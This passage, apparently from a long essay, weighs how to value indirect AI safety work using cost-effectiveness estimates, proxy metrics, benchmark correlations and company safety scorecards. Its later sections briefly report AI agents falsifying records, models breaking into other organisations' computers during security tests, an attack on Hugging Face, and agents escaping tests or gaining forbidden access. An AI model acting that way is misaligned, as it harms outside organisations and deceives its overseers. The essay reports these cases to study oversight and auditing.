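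Ord's question has a clear answer if every reasonable probability is above 50%. If the range runs from 40% to 70%, the group can answer it only by choosing a best guess. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, says that Greaves treated this approach as possibly correct, while Mogensen called it the "Naive Response". According to DiGiovanni's summary, Lewis argues that precise estimates lead to better decisions in practice, and that people's intuitions are probably at least slightly better than chance.

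*Should you go with your best guess?* counters that indeterminate beliefs can be rational too. DiGiovanni adds that nobody has direct evidence that people's intuitions about total consequences are accurate. Insisting on precise credences may not remove the problem, because *Simplifying cluelessness* (Trammell, 2019) describes a form of cluelessness that doesn't depend on imprecise credences.

Best guesses are easiest to defend when the group can check them later, as with a guess about whether companies will report their scores. Using them doesn't inherently favour direct work. With a best guess of 55%, the benchmark is worth +0.1, twice as much as fixing the fault, but at 52% fixing the fault would be better.

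### Choosing robust actions

*Clues for Consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, and recommends strategies based on those patterns. The argument assumes that new cases resemble old ones in relevant ways. Locking up dangerous pathogens has probably prevented accidents in many laboratories, so it is likely to do so in the next one. There is less evidence of this kind for AI agent safety benchmarks, which have a much shorter record.

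Direct work has side effects too, though it may seem more robust because its short causal chain makes the intended effect easier to predict. Fixing the fault might speed up the release of a model with a worse one, so a reliable +0.05 is probably optimistic. Control research also aims at fairly specific failures, and DiGiovanni's doubts apply to it in full. Someone looking for robust actions would therefore favour projects whose side effects are likely to be small compared with their benefits. Some indirect projects qualify, such as a channel for governments to warn each other about AI accidents.

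### Learning more before acting

The group could also run a private trial with a few companies before it decides whether to publish. Suppose the trial would show for certain whether publication would help. The group would then publish only if the result was good, so the trial's expected value would be *p*, or between 0.4 and 0.7 units, before subtracting the value of the resources it uses. At every probability in the range, this is at least 0.3 units better than publishing immediately and at least 0.4 better than doing nothing. If the resources are worth less than 0.3 units, the trial ranks above both options even under maximality.

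A less accurate trial can also be worthwhile. If it is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is correct, its advantage is at least 0.1 units before costs. At 70% accuracy, it might be no better than publishing immediately.

A trial can thus solve the problem of ranking, but only if it can detect the effects that matter. It could show within months whether companies use the scores to delay releases, but not whether the benchmark would eventually lead to more dangerous agents. The trial itself could also have unforeseen effects. This approach favours projects that produce observable results early. Many of those are direct, but a small trial of an indirect project can qualify too.

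### Keeping options open

Even without a trial, the group can wait, because it can publish later but can't withdraw a benchmark that other people have copied. The case for waiting depends on the opportunity lasting and the delay doing no harm. Neither is certain, because companies will keep releasing agents in the meantime, and customers may settle on a worse test.

A safety research programme can be hard to stop once people earn their living from it, because they have reasons to keep it going and outsiders may struggle to judge whether it still deserves support. This weakens an argument sometimes made for funding research of uncertain value, that stopping a programme is easier than starting one. Funders who want to keep their options open should decide in advance what evidence would make them stop. Direct work is not generally easier to reverse, since nobody can withdraw a published method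 for making AI models more obedient.

### Setting aside remote effects

Someone could also give effects in the distant future less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an effect a thousand years away counts for almost nothing, so tiny changes in the distant future no longer dominate the choice between charities. But many philosophers reject discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later. Discounting also does little to settle whether to publish the benchmark, because the group's main worries concern the next decade, and an effect ten years away still counts for about 74% of its full value.

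A newer proposal, *bracketing*, leaves out effects that nobody can assess, whether near or far. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, describes a version from a 2025 paper by Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé. A decision-maker sets aside everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, then adds up the effects on everyone else. This assumes that people can make a moral choice while ignoring effects that might be enormous.

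DiGiovanni suggests that accepting bracketing arguably means prioritising near-term causes. This would seem to favour publishing the benchmark, since users would benefit from agents that hide fewer mistakes. But the benchmark might also make an AI catastrophe that could kill those users more or less likely. If the possible change in their chance of survival matters more to them than having better agents, it is indeterminate whether publishing is good for them. Bracketing would then set them aside too, possibly leaving nobody whose interests clearly favour publication.

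## Estimating the size of an indirect contribution

A funder who believes that a benchmark or a warning channel does more good than harm still has to estimate how much good it does to decide whether it is worth the money. Measuring this directly would require comparing many civilisations that ran the project with many that didn't, but there is only one history, and nobody would be left to record an existential catastrophe. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviews ten ways of estimating what such projects achieve and rates randomised trials as impossible.

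Dividing the credit is a separate problem. Even if someone could rerun history and show that a better safety culture had cut risk by one percentage point, they still wouldn't know how much of that reduction to credit to one research paper. Researchers, managers, journalists and regulators might all have contributed to that culture.

### A three-step estimate

Suppose the existential risk from AI this century is 10%. Suppose also that safety culture at the leading companies accounts for a tenth of it by Ord's measure, so the best possible culture would cut the risk by one percentage point. A training programme moves the culture 1% of the way from its present state to the best one. If the effects are linear, the programme reduces risk by:

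10% × 10% × 1% = 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000

Funders call a hundredth of a percentage point a *basis point*. Reducing existential risk by one basis point would save 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation, so a tiny reduction can justify a large grant. But all three inputs are guesses, and this table gives each a tenfold range.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk from AI | 3.2% | 10% | 32% |
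| Share due to safety culture | 3.2% | 10% | 32% |
| Improvement from the programme | 0.32% | 1% | 3.2% |
| Reduction in risk | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 300 |

The results span a factor of a thousand, but if the errors in the three guesses are independent, they are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If each range also has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result runs from about 1 in 73,000 to 1 in 1,400, a factor of 54. However, someone who likes a programme may be too optimistic at every step, which would widen the range again.

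Thresholds can also make the linear estimate wrong, though not always. Perhaps culture makes no difference until it reaches some critical level. If that level is equally likely to be anywhere in the remaining range, the programme has a 1% chance of crossing it and removing the whole percentage point, so the expected reduction is still 1 in 10,000. The linear estimate is wrong when people know roughly where the threshold is. If it is in the next tenth of the range, the expected reduction is 1 in 1,000, and if it is in the top half, the programme achieves nothing by itself.

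Interactions are harder to account for. Training engineers to report warnings helps only where managers are willing to stop work. If a fifth of the risk comes from companies with such managers, the reduction falls to 1 in 50,000. But a second programme that won over the other managers would make the first five times as valuable. Hendrycks and Mazeika defend indirect work by pointing to feedback loops and interacting causes, so a linear estimate is least reliable for the work they defend.

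### Research years and "microdooms"

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, published cost-effectiveness models of *field-building*, or drawing people into AI safety research. The models count *quality-adjusted research years* (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of making models withstand inputs designed to fool them.

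The modellers weight other work against this standard. A professor counts as ten scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of one. Research on trojans counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and each year of delay reduces the value of research by 20%. The modellers add up participants' weighted research over their careers and subtract what they would have done without the programme.

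| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Paying a talented scientist to study trojans for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Trojan detection competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
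| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

On these figures, a party is about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a scientist. This result assumes that the party slightly changes what roughly 300 guests study for years afterwards, a change equal to about half a QARY per guest. The modellers estimated this change by asking people who ran such programmes for their beliefs and adjusting the answers for consistency, rather than by measuring it. They admit that this isn't a robust way to estimate such an important input, and add that plausible views about which research is relevant could change the results more than a thousandfold.

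CAIS chose not to convert QARYs into existential risk because that would require strong assumptions. QARYs also don't count work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders, and the modellers say they leave out thresholds, interactions and diffuse effects. A course that persuaded managers to stop dangerous tests would therefore be worth zero QARYs unless it also produced research.

A different estimate goes all the way to existential risk. It uses the *microdoom*, a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. The main version assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that reaching the ideal would cut risk by 20 percentage points, with returns that grow with the logarithm of the workforce. One more career then averts about this much risk:

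0.20 / (350 × ln 100,000) ≈ 0.00005, or 50 microdooms

A second version assumes that growing from 350 people to 10,000 would cut risk linearly by 10 percentage points, which gives 10 microdooms per person. A third assumes that the existing 350 people have already cut risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them are responsible for 90% of the reduction. Under those assumptions, the average person has averted 286 microdooms and the median person 31.

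The average is a poor guide to what a newcomer would add if the first researchers took the best opportunities. The logarithmic version also implies that the first 350 people have achieved half of what 100,000 could, which would be a remarkable success for such a young field. The size of the workforce is the only one of these inputs that comes from observation.

### Later estimates

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, estimated that one new graduate's career in AI safety is worth as much as donating $13.6 million to charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for charities that save the most lives per dollar. Hazem tried to use sceptical assumptions, including a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, and attributed that figure to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group then pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%, about 33 times as high.

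The result is roughly proportional to this input, so the group's real estimate would have produced a figure in the hundreds of millions. The $13.6 million figure didn't look wrong, because nobody has an independent idea of what the answer should be. A reader could catch the mistake only because Hazem had named a source. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

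NunoSempere's estimate, written some years before its publication, divides the AI safety community's total cost by the existential risk it has averted. The inputs are 300 to 10,000 people, $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, careers of 3 to 7 years so far, and a risk reduction of 0.01% to 2%. The result is between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point, about a 700-fold range. Combining the extreme inputs would widen the range to between about $300,000 and $10.5 billion. The estimate also assumes that the community has done more good than harm, which NunoSempere says isn't clear.

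| Estimate | Inputs with some evidence | Inputs that are mainly judgement |
|---|---|---|
| CAIS models | Costs and attendance at past events | Relevance of each topic, and how far a programme changes people's research |
| Microdooms | Size of the workforce | Ideal workforce, and how much risk it could remove |
| Hazem | Births per year, cost of saving a life, researchers' output | 5% less risk for each doubling of research, and a 30% allowance for replaceability |
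| NunoSempere | Salaries and career lengths | Risk averted by the whole community |

In every case, the missing evidence is about how much the work reduces risk.

### What researchers can measure

Of the three inputs to the estimate, researchers have the best chance of measuring the third, the improvement a programme makes. NunoSempere suggests comparing fellows whom a programme barely accepted with applicants it barely rejected, since the two groups should be similar. If 12 of 20 accepted applicants and 7 of 20 rejected ones later work on safety, the fellowship seems to have recruited five people. But with such small groups, the true number could be from none to 11. With the same proportions over five cohorts, the range would be about 12 to 38 people out of 100.

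A company could train four teams each quarter, in random order, and compare how often trained and untrained teams report problems. Every team would eventually get the training, so managers might accept this more readily than leaving some teams out. The comparison would understate the benefit if trained engineers taught colleagues on untrained teams.

Case tracing suits events that happen once. When Anthropic froze its training environments in April 2026, it relied on detection tools its engineers had built. An investigator could ask the engineers which published methods they had used and what they would have built without them, then check the answers against documents from the time. This can show that research influenced a decision, but people tend to trace successes, so a collection of these cases would exaggerate how often research matters.

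There are few ways to estimate the first two inputs other than asking experts. Hazem cites a forecasting tournament in which 80 specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while 89 people with strong forecasting records put it at 0.38%. The gap remained after the two groups discussed the question together. Collecting forecasts this way shows how much informed people disagree, but the average may be no more accurate than the individual answers. The method is more useful when forecasts can be checked within a few years, such as whether companies will adopt a new reporting rule.

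Good studies also take time. Claire Zabel, commenting on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, notes that GiveWell relies on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed, including one that took about eight years. An AI safety programme could be obsolete before such a study was finished.

### Dividing credit between two people

Ana builds a tool that detects when AI agents falsify their records, and Ben persuades a company to use it. Together they reduce risk by 6 units, and neither could have reduced it alone. Each has a counterfactual impact of 6 units, so adding their impacts together counts the same reduction twice, as can happen with Ord's overlapping factors.

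The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. It imagines the contributors joining in every possible order and averages what each one adds on joining. For two people, with *v* standing for the reduction that a given set of people achieves:

Ana's share = ½ × *v*(Ana) + ½ × [*v*(Ana and Ben) − *v*(Ben)]

| Situation | Ana alone | Ben alone | Both | Counterfactual credit (Ana, Ben) | Shapley credit (Ana, Ben) |
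|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 |
| Either could do the whole job | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 |
| Ana could do part of it alone | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 and 4 | 4 and 2 |

Sempere, who also wrote *Thresholds*, argues in an earlier post, *Shapley values* (2019), that Shapley values are better than counterfactual values when several people are involved. They are better for dividing a prize or comparing track records. If two funders each believe their grant produced all 6 units of risk reduction, they may together pay twice what the reduction is worth.

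But counterfactual impact is the right guide for someone deciding what to do next, provided they can predict what others will do. In the middle row, if Ben is certain to do the job, Ana should find another project, even though joining him would give her a Shapley credit of 3.

Shapley values are hard to measure because doing so would require observing the outcome for every possible combination of contributors, and ten contributors form 1,024 combinations. NunoSempere therefore calls them "even more impossible" than randomised trials, and suggests reducing an estimate in proportion to the number of people a project needs.

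### For and against rough numbers

Supporters of explicit estimates say that people who fund a project already judge its value, and that writing down the inputs lets others find mistakes. Hazem's correction is an example. Explicit estimates can also show that an unlikely danger deserves attention. The economist Charles Jones reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year (Stanford GSB, 2026).

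*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) is a summary of work by Jones, who it says concludes that the US should spend between 1% and 8% of its GDP on AI safety each year. A commenter pointed out that the summary doesn't give the risk reduction per dollar. Without that, the value Jones assigns to a life can help estimate what safety would be worth, but not whether spending would improve it.

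One objection is that a rough estimate should hardly change anyone's mind. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in 2011 that people should combine such estimates with their prior expectations. For example, a funder might expect a typical programme to reduce risk by 1 in a million, give or take a factor of 10, and then read an estimate of 1 in 10,000. If the estimate is also accurate to within a factor of 10, the estimate and the prior expectation deserve equal weight, and the best guess is 1 in 100,000. If it is accurate only to within a factor of 100, the best guess falls to about 1 in 400,000.

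In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) criticises a later stage of the calculation, where people multiply a reduction in risk by the value of humanity's future. He thinks they confuse risk in one period with risk over all time, ignore the other dangers humanity will face, and neglect changes in population.

The first two mistakes can matter enormously. If humanity faces a 20% risk every century, surviving this one brings an expected five centuries of human life, including the present one. Cutting this century's risk by 1 in 10,000 adds an expected 0.0005 centuries. If humanity were instead sure to last another million years after surviving this century, the same cut would add an expected century, about 2,000 times as much. Hendrycks and Mazeika calculate that a tenfold reduction in the chance of catastrophe makes civilisation last ten times as long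 on average, which is true only if the reduction is permanent.

Hazem's model avoids the second mistake by including a 2% risk of extinction from other causes in each generation. But it assumes a constant 3.3 billion births per generation, so the expected number of future births is about 165 billion. If each generation were a quarter smaller than the last, the expected number would be about 12 billion.

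*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) defends the case for reducing existential risk. A natural reply to Thorstad is that even a small chance of a long, safe future can account for most of the expected value. With a 1% chance of the million-year future, cutting this century's risk by 1 in 10,000 would be worth about 0.01 centuries, still 20 times the pessimistic figure. The result then depends on a probability that nobody can estimate well. Thorstad's criticisms matter much less to someone who counts only people alive today, and they don't change the estimate of how much a programme cuts this century's risk.

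### Decisions that don't need precise numbers

A funder can sometimes act on a very uncertain estimate. NunoSempere suggests that funders should be eager to pay about $5.4 million for a basis point of risk reduction, which is the money available divided by the total risk, and should refuse to pay more than about $3 billion. If the training programme costs $500,000, the top of the 90% range with independent errors is $3.7 million per basis point, so the programme looks worth funding, provided it doesn't do harm. If it costs $5 million, the range is $0.7 million to $37 million, so the estimate doesn't show whether to fund it. Even a perfect measurement of the programme's effect on culture would leave a 26-fold range, because the other two inputs would be just as uncertain.

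Choosing between two programmes that improve the same factor is much easier. The total risk and the factor's share of it affect both programmes equally, so the funder needs to know only which one improves the factor more per dollar. CAIS estimated that cutting $75,000, mostly prize money, from its workshop's budget would more than double the workshop's cost-effectiveness while losing less than a third of the benefit. This comparison doesn't require knowing how much existential risk a research year averts, but it does depend on how many researchers would still submit papers for a smaller prize, which CAIS could find out by offering one.

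## Proxy measures and outside ratings

A funder comparing two programmes that try to improve safety culture needs some way to measure that culture. Outsiders see little of an AI company's culture, and nobody can directly observe how much existential risk the company creates. Funders, regulators and journalists therefore use *proxy metrics*, which are measurable quantities that stand in for unobservable ones. For example, a company's safety grade might stand in for the risk it poses.

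Indirect research has to pass through several steps before it lowers risk:

Research → adoption → changed conditions → lower risk

The common proxies measure different points along this chain.

| Proxy | What it measures | What else must be true before risk falls |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Research | Companies use the methods, and the methods work outside the laboratory |
| Benchmark scores | How a method or model performs on a test | The test resembles real use, and managers act on the result |
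| Safety budgets | A company's effort | The money buys useful work, and nobody has relabelled other work as safety |
| Company grades | Conditions, mostly as companies describe them | Staff do what the documents promise, and the promises are adequate |
| Incident reports | Failures that have already happened | Staff notice and report them, and catastrophes have similar causes |

A proxy closer to the outcome isn't always more accurate. Incident reports are the closest, but the construction companies with poor safety climates left a larger share of their injuries unreported than those with better ones. Publications are easy to count accurately, but they don't reduce risk if companies ignore them.

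### Researchers' claims about their own work

Researchers use the x-risk sheet to think about this whole chain, often before anyone has adopted their work. If a project reduces risk indirectly or diffusely, they have to name the contributing factors it affects. For anomaly detection, Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that better detectors could reduce alarm fatigue, automate parts of problem reports, make inspections cheaper, and trigger a fail-safe when a model meets an unfamiliar situation. They also expect detectors to add "nines" of reliability (a system that works 99.9% of the time has three nines).

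The sheet's main benefit is that it turns a vague hope into testable claims. A company could check for alarm fatigue by recording how often operators investigate warnings before and after it installs a new detector. It could also test the reliability claim, at least for a narrow task. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers would need about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure.

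But the sheet doesn't require anyone to run these tests. The researchers fill it in themselves, have an incentive to rate their own work generously, and may never look at it again. A completed sheet is therefore evidence that they have thought about how their work could help, not that it has helped. A conference could make the sheets more informative by asking researchers to update them after five years with evidence of who adopted the method and what changed.

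### When safety scores follow capability

A benchmark gives more objective results than a questionnaire, but it can measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is. The study follows earlier advice from Hendrycks, a co-author, to measure safety separately from capability.

The researchers collected 26 chat models' results on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics and common sense. They combined each model's results into one capability score, weighting the tests to make the models' scores differ as much as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks.

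Scores on two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences did correlate with capability. On MT-Bench, an AI model grades answers in 80 conversations by standards meant to match people's preferences. MT-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score. On Chatbot Arena, users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the correlation was 0.62. Both benchmarks correlated about as strongly with the computing power developers used to train the models.

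Ren and colleagues treat correlations under 0.40 as low, and they note that the capability tests correlated with each other at only 0.68 on average. Comparing the safety benchmarks with that average makes them look worse than they are, because their correlations are with a combined capability score, which is less noisy than any single test. If the combined score explains 71% of the variation, a typical capability test correlates with it at about √0.71, or 0.84. MT-Bench's correlation is very nearly that high, while Chatbot Arena's is noticeably lower. The Chatbot Arena figure is based on 26 models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.81.

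Ren and colleagues report high correlations with capability for many safety benchmarks besides these two. A critic might add that these two measure helpfulness, so more capable models would naturally do better on them, but companies often describe work on human preferences as alignment research. Ren and colleagues call it *safetywashing* when someone presents an improvement in capability as progress in safety. They also found it hard to guess in advance which benchmarks would track capability, so they want the designers of new ones to measure and report the correlation.

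A safety property can be important even if scores on its benchmark correlate highly with capability. If more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, their users are safer in that respect, though safety researchers deserve little of the credit. A benchmark also needs more than a low correlation to be good, since random scores would be uncorrelated with capability.

### Three company scorecards

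Several organisations rate whole companies instead of single models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies' safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. SaferAI has since updated its ratings. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much companies disclose.

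| | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | SaferAI, 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Indicators | 37 in six areas | 65 in four areas | 100 |
| Evidence | Public material up to 3 June 2026, and a survey that five companies answered | The published frameworks only | Seven companies' own reports, and researchers' reports on the other six |
| Graders | Seven outside experts | SaferAI's researchers | Two researchers for each score |
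| Weighting | Experts' judgement within each area, then an average across areas | Fixed weights, with the four areas equal | One point per indicator |
| Highest | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Mistral, F | Cohere, 8% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |

The AI Safety Index has the broadest scope, but its overall grade is a weak measure of existential risk because existential safety is only one of the six areas it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that area, a D+, while Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed. Another area includes whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing about policy. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims or assess how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, and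 that its method may undervalue safety culture. Security and safety culture are two of the main conditions that indirect work tries to improve.

SaferAI's scores measure what companies promise, so a company gets more credit for writing that it "will" do something than that it "may". The median score was only 18%, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, which suggests that companies could close much of the gap without new research. Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for all 780 scores, so anyone can challenge them. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. Their method can't detect a broken promise or a badly designed process. They mention that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a report on its evaluations, although it had committed to sharing the results.

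The transparency index gives small disclosures as much weight as important ones. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* awards Anthropic a point for naming the program that collects its web data and explaining how it respects websites' opt-outs. A company would get the same credit for disclosing how it prevents thieves from copying its models. The two researchers who scored the company agreed on 89% of their initial scores, compared with about 52% expected if they had awarded points at random at the average rate.

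The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much more secretive companies became. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of them stricter. Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

### How far the ratings agree

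The three scorecards cover different companies, so the following table compares each pair of scorecards only on the companies they share. A rank correlation of 1 means that both scorecards rank those companies in the same order.

| Scorecards | Companies in common | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 |
| AI Safety Index and transparency index | 8 | 0.79 |
| SaferAI and transparency index | 6 | 0.54 |

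With so few companies, one or two changes in rank can move these figures a lot. Anthropic comes first in all three ratings among the companies they share, but the ratings differ more on the others. SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while the AI Safety Index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. DeepSeek comes second to last in the AI Safety Index but slightly ahead of Meta in the transparency rating. The strongest agreement is between SaferAI and the AI Safety Index, partly because the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess safety frameworks.

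Investors have a similar problem with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). Correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while correlations between major agencies' credit ratings are above 0.9.

Berg and his co-authors traced 56% of the disagreement to measurement. One agency might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover, for example, and another by lawsuits. Another 38% came from scope, meaning which subjects an agency included, and 6% from the weights. They also found that agencies with a good opinion of a company overall tended to rate it higher on specific subjects. The AI Safety Index could have the same problem, because each expert grades a company on a whole area at once.

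The AI scorecards differ so much in scope that a similar breakdown would probably attribute more of their disagreement to scope. If so, adjusting the weights can't resolve that part of the disagreement. The transparency index suits a bank that wants to know where a model's training data came from, and SaferAI is a better starting point for a regulator interested in a company's commitments.

Agreement between raters wouldn't prove them right. Credit agencies broadly agreed about American mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and many of their highest ratings turned out badly wrong. But investors could at least compare those ratings with what borrowers later repaid.

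### Did the grades predict the incidents of 2026?

It is unclear whether anyone has tested an AI company scorecard against later incidents, but the events of 2026 allow a rough comparison. In the institute's winter 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a C+. Models from both companies later broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. In the summer edition, OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and used outside testers. One of OpenAI's tests led to the attack on Hugging Face about five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

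The indicators covered which dangers a company tested for and how thoroughly, but not whether it ran the tests securely. The omission was serious, though understandable before the incidents. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had already warned of a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices.

Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the most capable agents and test them heavily, so they have more opportunities for this kind of accident. They also searched their records and published what they found, whereas a company that failed the index might have had a similar incident without noticing. Their incidents therefore don't show that a high grade is a bad sign. A fair test would need every company to report incidents by the same rules, and would count incidents relative to how much each company used its agents.

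Even then, nine companies are too few to test whether grades predict incidents. The correlation would have to be at least 0.67 in magnitude to be clearly distinguishable from chance. If grades predicted incidents only as well as a group's safety climate predicts later injuries (a correlation of −0.24), researchers would need about 134 companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the link. They could get more data by comparing teams within companies or by grading the same companies for many years.

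### How targets distort measures

The Future of Life Institute hopes that public grades will put pressure on companies to improve. News coverage can add to that pressure, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gave more prominence to weakened commitments than to which company ranked first. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the institute's index after publishing a more detailed framework, but American and European legal deadlines were approaching, so the index may have done little to prompt the change. Companies can also refuse to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

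Pressure to improve a score can make the score less accurate, an effect known as *Goodhart's law*. Suppose a company has ten staff to divide between fixing safety problems and writing about safety. The rating gives one point for each person fixing problems and three for each person writing, because outsiders can see only the documents. With eight people fixing problems and two writing, the company scores 14. If it moves four people from fixing to writing, its score rises to 22, while its work on safety problems falls by half.

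A company that spends weeks answering questions can score higher on the transparency index than an equally open one that doesn't. After companies saw their initial scores and replied, their final scores were 9.7 points higher on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Many of these changes were probably fair corrections, since even a careful search misses things. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, an AI agent found information on about 13 of the 100 indicators that the human researchers had missed.

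Companies can also change the standard. A draft of xAI's framework included specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues report that the final version, published in August 2025, left them out, and that Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds. A rater who looked only at the final framework would not have known about the earlier thresholds.

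California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. This makes published promises more meaningful, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Ratings that penalise vague language counter that incentive, so ratings and fines may work better together than alone.

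### What an auditor can add

A company might be careful despite having a weak framework, or it might ignore an excellent one. Outsiders who see only public documents can't tell how careful a company is in practice, but an auditor with access to staff and records can. For example, an auditor who asked OpenAI in June 2026 to list all its tests and mark the ones its monitoring software covered could have discovered that nobody was using the software on the tests that led to the attack. An auditor who checked only whether OpenAI was following its published framework might not have asked for that list.

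Auditors also need to choose what they inspect. Suppose 5% of a company's tests have a serious mistake in their setup. An auditor who examines 20 tests at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one mistake, and examining 59 raises the chance to 95%. These figures don't apply if the company picks the tests.

Few of the existing arrangements provide this kind of access, and some of the most ambitious are only promises.

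| Arrangement | Status | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published frameworks, with fines for violating them |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Legal duties, which companies can meet by signing a voluntary code | Frameworks that companies submit to the EU's AI Office |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State rules for developers of the most advanced models |
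| White House accord | Voluntary and unenforceable | A commitment to internal controls and an outside auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI | Independent evaluators working inside the companies |

Illinois has also passed a relevant law, SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers as one of several reference points.

Embedded evaluators could learn more than visiting auditors because they would be present when managers made decisions. They could see whether anyone objected to a release and whether managers overrode the objection to meet a deadline. But people who work beside a company's staff for months may become reluctant to criticise them, particularly if the company can end the arrangement. Even in their six days at OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues worried about discouraging future invitations. The institute now asks in its survey about outside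 evaluators' financial, governance and commercial ties to the companies they assess. This is a good start, but it would be safer if a regulator chose the evaluators and paid them from a fee on the whole industry.

### Designing a better measure

Testing OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts, which makes pausing the default, could provide a more credible proxy than any overall grade. A regulator would first publish exactly what counts as a severe alert and a proper response, so that the company couldn't change the definitions after a bad result. Embedded evaluators would then stage realistic false emergencies at times the staff couldn't predict, and record what happened.

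Such drills would be hard to game, because the easiest way to score well would be to respond properly to every alert. They would also give clear results quickly. Suppose companies had to respond properly in at least 24 of 30 drills to pass. A company that responds properly 90% of the time would fail about 3% of the time, and one that does so only 60% of the time would pass about 2% of the time. The evaluators would have to limit the number of drills, however, or staff might start to assume that every alert was another drill.

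Researchers would still need to check whether companies that did well in the drills later had fewer serious incidents. They should count incidents such as agents escaping from tests or gaining forbidden access, since BP's low injury rate at Texas City was a poor guide to the danger of an explosion. If drill scores predicted those incidents across many teams and several years, funders could use the scores to judge a training programme long before anyone knew whether it had helped prevent a catastrophe.
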